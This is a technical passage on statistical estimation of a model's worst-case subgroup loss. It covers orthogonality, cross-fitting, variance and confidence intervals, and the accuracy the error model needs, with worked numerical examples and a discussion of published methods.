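Jeong and Namkoong (2020) introduced the corrected estimate in *Robust causal inference under covariate shift via worst-case subpopulation treatment effects*. Estimating treatment effects is harder than evaluating a predictive model, where the evaluator observes one loss per case. Each person either receives the treatment or doesn't, so researchers can't observe even a noisy measurement of its effect on any individual.

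In the full version of their work, Jeong and Namkoong fit one model for outcomes under treatment, another for outcomes without it, and a third for the propensity score, which is the probability that a person receives the treatment. They also fit a function that determines who belongs to the worst subgroup. Their correction term takes the difference between each outcome in that subgroup and its prediction, then divides it by the probability of the treatment status the person actually had. It adds the results for treated people and subtracts them for untreated ones. For a predictive model, the only outcome is the loss, and the evaluator sees it for everyone, so the correction needs no propensity score and the difference becomes L − μ̂.

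Jeong and Namkoong also describe two simpler estimates, the plug-in and one that uses only the observed outcomes, weighted by the propensity score. They chose the corrected version because it alone has Neyman orthogonality, which limits how much errors in the fitted parts affect the estimate. At α = 100%, their estimate reduces to a standard estimate of the average treatment effect, just as the version for predictive models reduces to the average loss.

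### Why small mistakes nearly cancel

Orthogonality means that small errors in the fitted parts change the estimate only to second order. If halving the error in a fitted part halves its effect on the result, the effect is first-order. If it cuts the effect to a quarter, the effect is second-order. To check for orthogonality, we can replace the sample mean in the simplified formula by the true population average and see how it responds when the error model or the threshold is slightly wrong. Write T(m, η) for its value when the evaluator uses a function m in place of μ and a number η in place of q:

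T(m, η) = η + E[1{m(Z) ≥ η}(μ(Z) − η)]/α

The conditional loss μ(Z) replaces L because the two have the same average at every z. T(μ, q) equals W_α when μ and q take their true values. If the derivatives of T are zero there, the estimate is orthogonal.

We first vary the error model, setting m = μ + rδ while keeping η at q. Here δ(z) is any bounded pattern of mistakes and r is its size. Changing m affects T only by moving people in or out of the selected group. A mistake of size r|δ| can move only people whose conditional loss is within r|δ| of the threshold, so μ − q is at most r|δ| for each of them. If conditional losses don't bunch up at q, the fraction of such people is also roughly proportional to r. The total effect is therefore proportional to r², and the derivative at r = 0 is zero.

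The same argument applies to any quantity that is the population average of the smallest or largest of several functions, the class of problems Semenova (2023) considers in *Aggregated Intersection Bounds and Aggregated Minimax Values*. If the fitted functions are accurate enough, picking the wrong one for some people has no first-order effect, because such mistakes mostly happen where the functions are nearly equal. For the tail average, the two functions are μ − q, which includes a person, and 0, which leaves them out.

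For the threshold, keep m at μ and vary η. T(μ, η) is then η + E(μ(Z) − η)₊/α, the expression that W_α minimises. Raising η by a small amount raises the first term by the same amount. It also lowers μ − η by that amount for everybody above the threshold. The derivative is

1 − P(μ(Z) ≥ η)/α

At η = q, exactly a fraction α of the population is above the threshold, so the derivative is 1 − α/α = 0.

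Suppose conditional losses are spread evenly between 0 and 0.40 and α is 20%. The threshold is then 0.32 and the worst-case loss is 0.36. If the threshold is 0.02 too high or too low, T is 0.3625, which is off by 0.0025. Doubling the threshold error to 0.04 quadruples the error in T to 0.01, giving 0.37.

Mistakes in the error model affect the plug-in and corrected estimates differently. Suppose the predictions are 0.04 too low for half the people at every level of conditional loss, and correct for the rest. In a large sample, the plug-in estimate would be 0.3425 and the corrected estimate 0.3575. If the mistakes were 0.08 instead, the estimates would be 0.33 and 0.35. The corrected estimate's error would quadruple, from 0.0025 to 0.01, so its advantage depends on the mistakes being small.

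The argument fails when many people have a conditional loss equal to the threshold. In the four-group population at α = 10%, the threshold is C's loss of 0.20, and 20% of people have a conditional loss at least that high. Setting the threshold 0.01 too low raises the result by 0.01, from 0.30 to 0.31. Subbaswamy and colleagues faced this problem because their shifting variables, which recorded whether doctors had ordered certain tests, were discrete. They add a tiny random number to each prediction before choosing the threshold. In the four-group case, this would select all of D and a random third of C, as the definition of the worst subgroup requires. Random numbers between 0 and ε change the worst-case loss by at most ε, and the researchers set ε to 0.00001.

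### A dispute over the threshold

Subbaswamy and colleagues had already published a corrected estimate for predictive models when Li and colleagues added their correction in 2024. Li and colleagues argue that the earlier estimator "does not appear debiased", which would undermine its confidence intervals.

Both estimators fit the threshold q̂ on the same data as the error model, and they differ only in how they use it. Subbaswamy and colleagues use q̂ throughout, so their estimate is the simplified formula above when no variables are held fixed. Li and colleagues use q̂ only to decide which cases enter the correction term. For the plug-in part, they minimise over η again on the held-out cases.

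Li and colleagues object that this makes the threshold a separate fitted quantity, so the estimate needs protection against errors in the threshold as well as in the error model. They see no such protection in the formula. They add that Jeong and Namkoong, whom Subbaswamy and colleagues cite in justification, never treated the threshold this way.

They are right that the estimate needs this protection, but the formula already provides it. The derivative with respect to the threshold is 1 − P(μ ≥ q)/α, which is zero without any extra term. The same is true when some variables F are held fixed and the threshold is a function q(F). A small error ε(F) in that function has a first-order effect of

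E[ε(F)(1 − P(μ ≥ q(F) | F)/α)]

Exactly a fraction α of each kind of patient lies above that kind's own threshold, so the inner bracket is zero for every F.

A direct comparison of the two estimates leads to the same conclusion. When no variables are held fixed and both estimates use the same μ̂ and q̂, they differ only in the plug-in part, η + mean of (μ̂ − η)₊/α. Subbaswamy and colleagues evaluate it at η = q̂, while Li and colleagues minimise it over η. The first estimate is therefore never lower than the second, and the gap is roughly proportional to the squared distance between q̂ and the minimising value. In the ten-case table with q̂ = 0.25, the first estimate is 0.5625 and the second is 0.55. Both papers assume that q̂ is accurate enough for this gap to shrink faster than the standard error as the sample grows. Under that assumption, if one estimate is free of first-order error, so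 is the other.

Kallus reached this result independently of the dispute. His estimate of the average effect on the worst-affected people has the same form as the simplified formula, with a signal of the treatment effect in place of the loss and the lowest effects in place of the highest losses. He treats the threshold as a fitted quantity, alongside the treatment-effect model, the outcome model and the propensity score, and makes the estimate orthogonal to all four. His main theorem shows that, if the fitted parts are accurate enough, the estimate behaves in large samples as if the analyst had known their true values. He explains that a rough threshold is enough because the quantity of interest is the optimum over thresholds, and small errors in the threshold barely change the value near the optimum.

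The criticism of the written proof is partly justified. Subbaswamy and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem to obtain their derivative, and Li and colleagues point out that the theorem concerns optimised quantities, whereas the formula in the proof contains a fitted threshold and no optimisation. But ordinary differentiation gives the derivative without the theorem. The proof is also loose in another place, where it moves the selection indicator in a straight line from its true to its fitted value, although the paper defines it as either 0 or 1. This does no harm at the true values, because L − μ(Z) averages zero whichever cases the indicator selects. (The proof also writes the minimum share as α, unlike the paper's main text.)

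The objection thus identifies a flaw in the proof but not in the estimator. The abstract of the version Li and colleagues published in *Mathematics of Operations Research* doesn't mention the dispute, though abstracts rarely go into such detail. For an evaluator, the choice between the two estimators matters much less than the quality of the error model's ranking, which affects both equally.

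## Sample splitting and the calculation of the confidence interval

An evaluator needs the observed losses twice, once to fit the error model and once to measure the average loss in the group it selects. Using the same cases for both makes the worst-case loss look too high, because the error model selects cases whose losses were high partly by chance, and those same losses then go into the estimate.

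Suppose a model's true error rate is 10% for every kind of person, so W_α is 10% at every α. The attributes divide the 5,000 test cases into 1,000 kinds of person with five cases each. An error model fitted to these same cases predicts the average observed loss for each kind. By chance, about 59% of the kinds have no errors, 33% have one error and 8% have two or more. The worst 20% therefore consists of every kind with at least two errors and enough kinds with one error to make up the 20%. These kinds average 1.45 errors in five cases, so the estimated worst-case loss is 29%, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 32%. The correction term can't remove this overestimate, because it only works on cases that were not used to fit the error model.

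### Cross-fitting

The simplest remedy is to fit the error model on half of the data and calculate the estimate on the other half. However, only half of the losses then count towards the estimate, which makes its standard error about 41% larger. Cross-fitting avoids this by using every case for both purposes, but never for both at once. With 5,000 cases and five folds, the procedure of Li and colleagues works as follows:

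1. Divide the cases at random into five folds of 1,000.
2. Set one fold aside and fit the error model to the other 4,000 cases.
3. Without using the fold set aside, find the threshold q̂ that a fraction α of the error model's predictions exceed.
4. Predict the loss for each of the 1,000 cases set aside, select those with predictions of at least q̂, and calculate the corrected estimate on this fold.
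5. Do the same with each of the other folds set aside in turn, and average the five estimates.

In the example above, each error model would still select kinds of people who had been unlucky in the fitting data. But their bad luck would not carry over to the held-out fold, so the estimate would be close to 10%.

The five error models differ slightly, so each selects its own version of the worst group. An evaluator can see who is in that group by recording, for each case, whether the error model trained without that case selected it. The algorithm of Subbaswamy and colleagues returns this record along with the estimate.

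Finding the threshold requires only the error model's predictions, which depend on a case's attributes and not on its loss. An evaluator can therefore use unlabelled data (cases with known attributes but unknown outcomes), which are often easy to obtain. A hospital might have confirmed diagnoses for 5,000 patients but the age, sex and medical history of 200,000. Jeong and Namkoong point out that with enough such cases, the threshold can be as close as desired to the true cut-off for the error model's predictions.

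Flexible error models tend to make more extreme predictions for the cases they were fitted to than for new ones. A threshold based on the fitting data can therefore be too high and select less than a fraction α of the held-out fold. Using unlabelled data to set the threshold also avoids this smaller problem, but the threshold will still be wrong if the unlabelled cases don't come from the same population as the test data.

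### What splitting costs

Each error model is fitted to half of the data with two folds, 80% with five and 90% with ten. Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern (2022), in *Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators*, warn that using less data for fitting can be a problem in small and moderate samples. An error model fitted to less data tends to rank people less accurately, which lowers the estimate of the worst-case loss.

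Using more folds leaves more data for fitting but makes each held-out fold smaller. With 1,000 cases, ten folds and α = 5%, each fold contains only about five cases from the worst group. Li and colleagues minimise over η separately in each fold, which lowers the estimate slightly when so few cases determine the minimum. Jeong and Namkoong used three folds in their analyses.

The result also depends on the random split. In *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025), Fava notes that researchers with the same dataset may reach different conclusions about statistical significance just because they split it differently. Averaging over several splits makes this less likely, and he proves that each additional split reduces the variation. But it can take hundreds of splits before p-values are reproducible to the chosen tolerance, as it did in all three applications of five-fold cross-fitting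 examined in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics* (2023).

Averaging over splits removes only the variation that comes from splitting. The data are still a single sample from the population, so the confidence interval stays about as wide. An evaluator should choose the number of splits beforehand, since trying several numbers and reporting the most favourable result would introduce a new selection effect.

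The folds are not fully independent, because the cases in each fold help to fit the error models for the others. The usual standard error does not account for this dependence. Ignoring it is harmless if the error models all identify nearly the same worst group, but they can't do so when everyone has the same conditional loss.

Suppose half the population lives in the north and half in the south, both regions have the same true loss, and the evaluator uses two folds and α = 50%. If the north has the higher observed loss in both folds, both error models select it and both estimates are too high. If the north has the higher observed loss in one fold and the south in the other, each error model selects the region with the lower observed loss in the fold used to evaluate it, and both estimates are too low. Since the two estimates tend to err in the same direction, averaging them removes less error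 than the formula assumes. Direct calculation shows that a nominal 95% interval covers the true value only about 92% of the time.

Fava (2026), in *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity*, found the same problem when comparing a fitted model with a constant prediction and when testing whether a model has any predictive power, in simulations where the data contained nothing to learn. With 1,000 or 2,000 cases, the usual 95% intervals covered the true value between 84.5% and 92.8% of the time, and coverage was lowest for random forests. Fava's corrected standard error, which includes an estimate of the correlation between folds, raised coverage to between 94.1% and 95.8%. To estimate that correlation, he refitted the learner 1,000 times on random halves of the folds. He does not consider the worst-case loss, but the group selected for it is just as arbitrary when conditional losses don't differ.

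### When splitting is unnecessary

Chen and colleagues show that some estimates don't need sample splitting if the learner is stable, meaning that replacing one case in the fitting data barely changes its predictions. The change must shrink faster than 1/√n as the number of cases n grows. Their main example is bagging, which averages many models fitted to random subsamples. Bagging meets this condition if the subsamples are drawn without replacement and their size grows more slowly than √n. With 10,000 cases, √n is 100, which suggests subsamples of well under 100 cases. Models fitted to so few cases may miss the combinations of attributes that define the worst group.

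Their main theorem also requires the estimate to depend smoothly on the fitted functions. A case enters or leaves the worst group all at once when its prediction crosses the threshold, so the theorem does not directly cover the worst-case loss.

An analyst can also restrict the error model to a simple class of functions. Kallus notes that the analyst can fit everything once on the whole sample if the fitted functions belong to a Donsker class. In such a class, sample averages approach population averages at the usual rate for all the functions at once, which limits how closely any function can fit the noise. Linear models with a fixed number of terms are a typical example, but large neural networks generally don't qualify.

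A simple class does not remove the need for sample splitting when conditional losses are all equal. Suppose the 5,000 cases with a 10% error rate fall into ten groups of 500 instead of 1,000 groups of five. Without splitting, the two worst groups have an average observed error rate of about 11.7%. This is much closer to 10% than the earlier 29%, but the standard error is only 0.95 percentage points, so the estimate is still almost two standard errors too high. Kallus's assumptions exclude this case because they require the conditional values to vary continuously around the threshold. Cross-fitting is the safer default because an evaluator rarely knows in advance whether this requirement holds, and fitting a few extra error models usually takes little compute.

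### The variance of the estimate

The standard error comes from the influence function, which gives each case's contribution to the error of the estimate. In a large sample, if the error model is accurate enough, the estimate differs from W_α by roughly the average of

ψ = q + 1{μ(Z) ≥ q}(L − q)/α − W_α

over all the cases. Its mean is zero, and the squared standard error is its variance divided by n.

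Only the middle term of ψ varies between cases. It is zero for everyone outside the worst group. Inside the group, which makes up a fraction α of the population, it equals (L − q)/α. Write W for W_α and V for the variance of the observed loss L within the worst group. In that group L − q has mean W − q and variance V, so the mean square of the middle term over the whole population is

α × [V + (W − q)²]/α² = [V + (W − q)²]/α

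Its mean over the population is W − q. Subtracting the square of that mean gives the variance:

n·SE² = [V + (1 − α)(W − q)²]/α

The term V/α is what we would get by averaging the losses of nα people from a known group. The other term arises because the evaluator has to estimate the group's boundary from a sample. If the sample contains too many people from the worst group, they push people near the threshold out of the tail, and the tail average rises. At α = 100% this term disappears and V is the variance of the loss in the whole population, as for an ordinary average.

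The papers write the variance differently. Li and colleagues give it as

Var[(μ(Z) − q)₊]/α² + Var[1{μ(Z) ≥ q}(L − μ(Z))]/α²

The variance grows roughly as 1/α if V and W − q stay roughly constant, although Subbaswamy and colleagues likewise describe it as growing with 1/α² (in their notation, 1/(1−α)²). Both quantities inside the square brackets are zero for everyone outside the worst group, so their variances shrink roughly in proportion to α, which cancels one of the two factors of 1/α. V cannot exceed 0.25 for losses of 0 or 1, but for unbounded losses, such as squared errors, it may increase as α falls, and the variance then grows faster than 1/α.

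The difference matters for planning. If α falls from 20% to 5% and the bracket in the simplified formula stays the same, the standard error doubles. It would quadruple if the variance grew as 1/α².

### One interval worked out

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 cases with losses of 0 or 1 and sets α = 20%. The estimated worst-case loss is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.30. For a loss of 0 or 1, the variance is the mean times one minus the mean, so V = 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. The formula gives

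n·SE² = [0.24 + 0.80 × 0.10²]/0.20 = 1.24

The standard error is √(1.24/10,000), or about 0.011. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.022, so the 95% interval runs from 0.378 to 0.422. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the losses of the 2,000 selected people. If the evaluator had known the group's boundary in advance, the standard error would have been 0.0110 instead of 0.0111.

Kallus calculates the same thing without estimating V and W separately. Each case gets a score, q̂ + 1{μ̂(Z) ≥ q̂}(L − q̂)/α, where the error model μ̂ and the threshold q̂ were fitted without that case. The estimate is the mean of the scores, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. In this example, the score can take only three values.

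| Type of case | Number of cases | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Not selected | 8,000 | 0.30 |
| Selected, loss 0 | 1,200 | −1.20 |
| Selected, loss 1 | 800 | 3.80 |

The mean of these scores is 0.40 and their variance is 1.24, as before.

An evaluator who only wants to show that the loss is acceptable can use a one-sided bound. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the estimate gives an upper limit of 0.418. The true worst-case loss exceeds a limit calculated this way in about 5% of repeated samples.

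### Why a better estimator would not narrow the interval

Jeong and Namkoong prove that no regular estimator of the worst-case treatment effect has a smaller asymptotic variance than theirs. An estimator is regular if changes of order 1/√n in the population don't change how its errors are distributed in large samples. This condition excludes estimators that do unusually well for one population at the expense of others very close to it.

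Their proof considers families of populations that include the true population and can be described with a few parameters. For each family, classical theory gives a lower limit on the variance of any regular estimator. A regular estimator that doesn't assume a particular family can't have a variance below the largest of these limits, which equals the variance of the influence function. The cross-fitted estimate reaches this limit. For predictive models, Li and colleagues derive their estimate from the corresponding influence function, which leads to the variance formula above.

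In large samples, a narrower interval requires more data, a larger α or stronger assumptions about the population. Jeong and Namkoong use the limit to plan sample sizes. A one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power requires about 6.2 × (n·SE²)/ε² cases, where ε is the difference to be detected. With the numbers above, an evaluator would need about 8,500 cases to show that a worst-case loss of 0.40 is below a threshold of 0.43.

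### Comparing two subgroup sizes

An evaluator may want to know how much worse the model does on its worst fifth of the population than on the whole population. The two estimates use the same cases, so treating them as independent gives the wrong interval. Kallus instead calculates both scores for each case, subtracts one from the other, and takes the mean and standard error of the differences. Both scores use the same error model, and only the threshold changes with α.

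Suppose the overall error rate in the worked example is 15%. At α = 100%, a case's score is its loss, and the mean difference is 0.25. The differences have a variance of 0.84, which gives a 95% margin of 0.018. Treating the two estimates as independent would give a margin of 0.023. The scores become more similar as the two values of α get closer, and the width of the interval for the difference shrinks to zero.

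### Restoring the right order

The true worst-case loss can't rise as α increases, but the corrected estimate can. In the ten-case table of the previous section, the two cases with the highest predictions have an average loss of 0.50, and the top three average 0.67. The average rises because the third case was an error, although the error model ranked it below a case that the model got right. The plug-in estimate doesn't have this defect. Jeong and Namkoong acknowledge the defect and say it is unclear whether any estimator can be orthogonal, efficient and monotone at once.

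Kallus fixes the order afterwards by rearrangement, which means sorting the estimates. For the top one, two, three and four cases in the table, the average losses are 1.00, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.50. Sorting them from highest to lowest gives 1.00, 0.67, 0.50 and 0.50. Because the true curve also falls, sorting can't increase the overall error of the estimates, and Kallus notes that it doesn't affect the statistical inference.

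The certificate size is the smallest α at which the worst-case loss is acceptable. If the estimated loss goes up and down as α rises, it may cross the acceptable level several times. Li and colleagues avoid this by using the plug-in estimate, which always falls as α rises, so they can find the crossing by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of α that contains it.

However, the certificate then has the same errors as the plug-in estimate. In the earlier population of four groups, an acceptable loss of 0.20 gives a true certificate size of 30%. If regularisation moves every prediction halfway to the overall average, the plug-in estimate gives a certificate size of 10.5%. The evaluator would conclude that the model is acceptable for every subgroup larger than about a tenth of the population, although the worst fifth has a loss of 0.25. Using the corrected estimates, sorted into the right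 order, avoids this first-order error.

### Intervals for a whole curve

All the intervals so far are pointwise: each has 95% coverage for one value of α chosen in advance. An evaluator who plots the estimate against α gets many such intervals, and the chance that all of them contain their true values is usually below 95%. Kallus studied a hypothetical change in job counselling for unemployed people in France and plotted pointwise 90% intervals at 100 values of α. If each has exactly 90% coverage, an average of ten of the 100 will miss the true value. The misses tend to occur in runs, because estimates at neighbouring values of α use nearly the same people.

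The same problem arises when an evaluator looks along the curve for the most striking result and reports the interval at that α, because the same data then determine both α and the estimate. Li and Imai (2023) explain in *Statistical Performance Guarantee for Subgroup Identification with Generic Machine Learning* that a pointwise interval generally loses its coverage guarantee in this situation.

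A simultaneous band covers the whole curve with the stated probability, so it remains valid however the evaluator chooses α. For a few values chosen in advance, raising the coverage of each interval is enough. Five intervals with 99% coverage all contain their true values at least 95% of the time, and each is about 31% wider than a 95% interval. For many values, this method makes the intervals wider than necessary because it ignores the correlation between the estimates. Kallus suggests using the covariances between the scores at different values of α instead.

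Li and Imai construct a confidence band for the average treatment effect among the people whom a fixed score ranks highest, and the band covers every group size at once. They simulate how the estimation errors vary together across group sizes, which doesn't require refitting the model that produces the score. In an example with 2,500 people, their bands were on average 39% to 46% wider than pointwise ones for groups of 5% or more. Because the band describes the group that the score selects, a band for losses would understate the worst-case loss if the error model ranked people badly.

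A certificate size based on the estimates alone will be too small about half the time, because the estimated loss at the true certificate size is too low about half the time. Using pointwise upper bounds instead is safer, but an evaluator who searches the whole curve for the smallest α that passes still has many opportunities to find a bound that is too low by chance.

Because the true curve never rises with α, the evaluator can certify a subgroup size without a simultaneous band. The evaluator lists the sizes in advance, starts with the largest, and moves down until a one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss first exceeds the acceptable level. The last size to pass is certified. The evaluator can certify too small a size only if the largest listed size with an unacceptable true loss passes. That size depends on the population, not the sample, so an ordinary 95% bound leads to this mistake at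 most about 5% of the time. Li and Imai can't use this method because the average effect in their groups may rise and fall with size. The certificate guarantees only that the loss is acceptable, and an interval for the loss at the chosen size still requires a simultaneous band.

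## How accurate the error model must be

Orthogonality makes the effect of small mistakes in the error model second-order, but the confidence interval doesn't account for this effect, because its width reflects only how the losses vary from one sample to another. The remaining bias shifts the whole interval, and if the shift is large compared with the standard error, the interval misses the true worst-case loss too often. A shift of half a standard error lowers the coverage of a 95% interval to 92%, a shift of one standard error to 83%, and a shift of two to 48%.

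### Convergence rates

A convergence rate describes how fast an error shrinks as the sample grows. The standard error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of cases, so 100 times as many cases make it ten times smaller. Flexible learning methods usually improve more slowly. If an error model's mistakes shrink in proportion to n^(−1/4), making them ten times smaller requires 10,000 times as many cases.

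Mistakes of that size in the error model would invalidate a confidence interval around the plug-in estimate, because they shift the estimate in proportion to their size, and that shift would grow relative to the standard error as data accumulated. The shift in the corrected estimate is proportional to the square of the mistakes, so if the mistakes shrink like n^-a with sample size n, the shift shrinks like n^-2a.

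| Cases n | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/3) squared | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/4) squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.178 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.0022 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.032 | 0.001 |

The borderline rate is n^(−1/4). If the error model's mistakes shrink at this rate, their square shrinks as fast as the standard error, so the shift stays at a fixed number of standard errors. If they shrink faster, the shift eventually becomes negligible. But mistakes of 0.1·n^(−1/4) and 10·n^(−1/4) shrink at the same rate even though the second are 100 times larger, so an evaluator can't determine from the rate alone whether 10,000 cases are enough.

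### The two parts of the remaining error

In a very large held-out sample, the corrected estimate equals

T(μ̂, q̂) = q̂ + E[1{μ̂(Z) ≥ q̂}(μ(Z) − q̂)]/α

To see how far this is from W_α, we can compare both with q̂ + E(μ(Z) − q̂)₊/α, the value for an evaluator who knows every conditional loss but uses the slightly wrong threshold q̂. The difference T(μ̂, q̂) − W_α then splits into

[q̂ + E(μ(Z) − q̂)₊/α − W_α] − E[|μ(Z) − q̂| · 1{wrong side}]/α

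The bracket is the effect of the misplaced threshold. It can't be negative, because W_α is the minimum of the same expression over all thresholds. Its slope at q is zero, and its curvature is f/α, where f is the density of the conditional loss at the threshold. (Raising the threshold by a small step h moves a fraction fh of the population from above it to below it.) A misplaced threshold therefore pushes the estimate up by about

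f(q̂ − q)²/(2α)

The other term comes from cases on the wrong side, meaning that μ(Z) and μ̂(Z) lie on opposite sides of q̂. Leaving out a person whose conditional loss is above q̂ lowers the estimate, and so does including one whose conditional loss is below it. Let δ be the error model's largest error. A person can be on the wrong side only if their conditional loss is within δ of q̂. This band contains about 2fδ of the population, and each person in it contributes at most δ, so the push downwards is at most about

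2fδ²/α

That limit is loose, because people in the band are on average only δ/2 from the threshold. Even if the error model misplaced all of them, the estimate would fall by fδ²/α. In his proof for treatment effects, Kallus bounds the same two parts with looser constants.

Both parts appear in the earlier population, where conditional losses are spread evenly between 0 and 0.40 and f is 2.5. At α = 20%, predictions 0.04 too low for half the people gave a corrected estimate of 0.3575 instead of 0.36. The misplaced threshold adds 0.0025, and the people on the wrong side subtract 0.005. With 10,000 cases and losses of 0 or 1, the standard error is about 0.011, so this shift reduces coverage by less than one percentage point.

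A different pattern with the same largest error can shift the estimate much more. Suppose the predictions are 0.04 too low for everyone just above the threshold and 0.04 too high for everyone just below it. The estimate then falls by 0.02, or nearly two standard errors, and coverage drops to about 54%. To keep the shift below a quarter of a standard error under any pattern, the largest error would have to be below about 0.015. With a million cases, it would have to be below 0.005 because the interval is ten times narrower.

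The threshold rarely causes a separate problem. If every prediction is within δ of the truth, then the value that a fraction α of the predictions exceed is within δ of the true threshold q. Kallus proves that the error in the estimate q̂ is at most on the order of δ or 1/√n, whichever is larger. He also shows that the error model's mistakes add only negligible random variation on held-out data, as long as they shrink to zero, however slowly.

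### The published conditions

Jeong and Namkoong, Subbaswamy et al., and Li et al. all assume that the largest error and the gap between q̂ and the exact cut-off for the predictions both shrink faster than n^(−1/3). Kallus only needs the largest error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), the borderline in the table, and needs no separate condition on the cut-off.

The two conditions differ because of how they were proved. Li and colleagues bound the remaining error by the largest error times the share of people on the wrong side. When the largest error shrinks like n^(−1/3), their bound on that share shrinks only like n^(−1/6), so the product shrinks like n^(−1/2). But the band argument above shows that the share is at most proportional to δ, so the product is at most proportional to δ². An error that shrinks like n^(−1/4) should therefore be enough for their estimator too.

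According to Subbaswamy and colleagues, if the error model never approaches the true conditional loss, the estimate need not approach the true worst-case loss. If the error model approaches the true conditional loss too slowly, the estimate may still approach the true worst-case loss, but the variance formula and the intervals may be wrong. When the evaluator holds some variables fixed, the threshold function q(F) must meet the condition for every kind of patient at once.

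All four papers also assume that the conditional loss has a density at the threshold. Both parts of the remaining error contain f, so the argument fails if many people share the threshold value exactly. If nobody has a conditional loss near the threshold, q may not be unique. In the earlier four-group population at α = 20%, for example, any threshold between 0.10 and 0.20 separates the same people. Kallus points out that when the conditional values are discrete, q is not unique at only finitely many values of α.

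The three papers with the n^(−1/3) condition make the stronger assumption that every blend of the true function and the fitted one, including the fitted one alone, has a density. An error model made of decision trees produces only finitely many different predictions, so its predictions have no density. The gradient-boosted trees that Li and colleagues use in their simulation therefore don't strictly satisfy the assumption. Adding a tiny random number to each prediction, as Subbaswamy and colleagues do for discrete attributes, fixes this with almost no downside.

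### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers usually judge a regression by its average squared error, but that average can be small even when the model is badly wrong about a few people. Suppose 2% of a population have a conditional loss of 0.60, and the rest have losses spread evenly between 0 and 0.40. An error model that predicts 0.10 for the 2% and is exactly right about everyone else has a mean absolute error of only 0.01.

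At α = 20%, the true worst-case loss is 0.387. The error model replaces the 2% with people near the threshold, so the corrected estimate settles at 0.359. With 10,000 cases, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors. If the error model had instead been wrong by one percentage point for everyone, the estimate could have fallen by at most about 0.001.

Orthogonality generally protects less when the evaluator knows less about how the mistakes are distributed. If every mistake is at most δ, the remaining error is of order δ². If the evaluator knows only the root-mean-square error ε, the remaining error is of order ε^(4/3). If the evaluator knows only the mean absolute error, the remaining error can be of first order, and the benefit of orthogonality is lost. Kallus's bound on the threshold, once squared, has the same powers. If the condition were on the root-mean-square error alone, that error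 would therefore have to shrink faster than n^(−3/8), which is 0.032 at 10,000 cases, compared with 0.1 for n^(−1/4).

The error model is accurate enough if its largest error is small, but it can also be accurate enough with some large errors. A huge mistake about one person in 10,000 hardly affects the estimate for the worst fifth of the population, and mistakes about people far from the threshold matter only if they move those people across it.

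### What makes an error model accurate enough

One way to guarantee a rate is to assume that the conditional loss is smooth. If it has s derivatives and depends on d continuous attributes, the best achievable largest error shrinks roughly like

n^(−s/(2s + d))

Charles Stone published this classical result in 1982. Kallus uses it to show that more than d/2 derivatives are enough for his condition. By the same formula, the n^(−1/3) condition requires more than d derivatives.

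If the conditional loss has two derivatives, a common assumption in statistics, the n^(−1/4) condition allows at most three continuous attributes and the n^(−1/3) condition allows one. With ten attributes, the error shrinks like n^(−1/7), so halving it takes 128 times as much data. More data then makes the interval less reliable, because the squared error shrinks more slowly than the standard error. With 100 times as many cases, the shift can be 2.7 times as large, measured in standard errors. These figures are for the function that is hardest to learn at a given smoothness, and a real conditional loss may be much easier.

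Another possible assumption is sparsity, meaning that only a few of many attributes matter. For a linear model with d candidate attributes, Jeong and Namkoong require the number that matter, multiplied by log d, to be far below n^(1/3). Kallus requires the same product to be far below √n. With n = 10,000 cases and d = 100 candidate attributes, the number that matter must be well below 5 under Jeong and Namkoong's condition and well below 22 under Kallus's.

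Even these numbers may be too optimistic. Jeong and Namkoong's theorem assumes a limit on the largest error, but they derive their condition from a bound on the root-mean-square error. Kallus's condition also matches the usual rate for the root-mean-square error. In a sparse linear model, the largest error can exceed the root-mean-square error by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of relevant attributes.

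Subbaswamy and colleagues name neural networks as a method that the n^(−1/3) condition allows, but the same substitution affects them. They cite Jeong and Namkoong, whose result again limits the root-mean-square error and assumes that the network can represent the true function exactly. It also requires the number of parameters, multiplied by the depth and a logarithmic factor, to be far below n^(1/3). With a million cases, n^(1/3) is 100, so the result covers only tiny networks. Large networks often predict far better than such bounds suggest, but an evaluator who uses one is relying on experience because the theorem doesn't cover it.

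An evaluator also can't confirm from the data that the condition holds, because they can't tell how much of the squared error on held-out cases comes from the scatter of individual losses. In the example with the overlooked 2%, the faulty error model has a mean squared error of 0.154, and a perfect one would have 0.149. An evaluator who sees only the 0.154 can't tell that 0.149 was possible.

A check can reveal a bad error model, though. Among 10,000 cases, the overlooked group has about 200 people and 120 errors, while the error model predicts only 20 errors, so anyone who examined that group would notice immediately. But it is hard to know which group to examine, because the error model was supposed to find it. A smaller region of high loss may contain too few cases for any check to detect it.

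### What a wrong error model can still show

Suppose that, as the data grow, the error model settles on some function m that is not the true conditional loss. Let η be the value that exactly a fraction α of its predictions exceed. A lemma that Kallus proves for treatment effects, turned round for losses, gives

η + E[1{m(Z) ≥ η}(μ(Z) − η)]/α ≤ W_α

The group that m selects has a share of exactly α, so the left-hand side is that group's true average loss, which can't exceed the worst group's average loss.

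In large samples, the estimate therefore converges to a value at or below the true worst-case loss, even if the error model is wrong. If the estimate is unacceptably high, the evaluated model performs badly on a subgroup of the chosen size, and the evaluator can list the people in it. A low estimate is ambiguous because the error model may have failed to find the worst subgroup. An error model that ranks people at random selects a random sample, so the corrected estimate equals the average loss at every α. In the earlier population of four groups, that average is 0.105, while the true worst-case loss at α = 5% is 0.40.

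A bad error model therefore invalidates a certificate of safety, though not evidence of a problem. If the error model ranks people badly, the certified size will tend to be too small, and the guarantee will cover subgroups on which the model being evaluated fails.

Kallus concludes from the one-sided result that an analyst who only wants to demonstrate harm can use a simple model that is probably wrong, such as a linear regression. The fitted model converges quickly to its limit, so the bound is accurate to the usual order of 1/√n. Kallus used a linear regression in his study of French job counselling, and the direction of his bound doesn't depend on the effects being linear.

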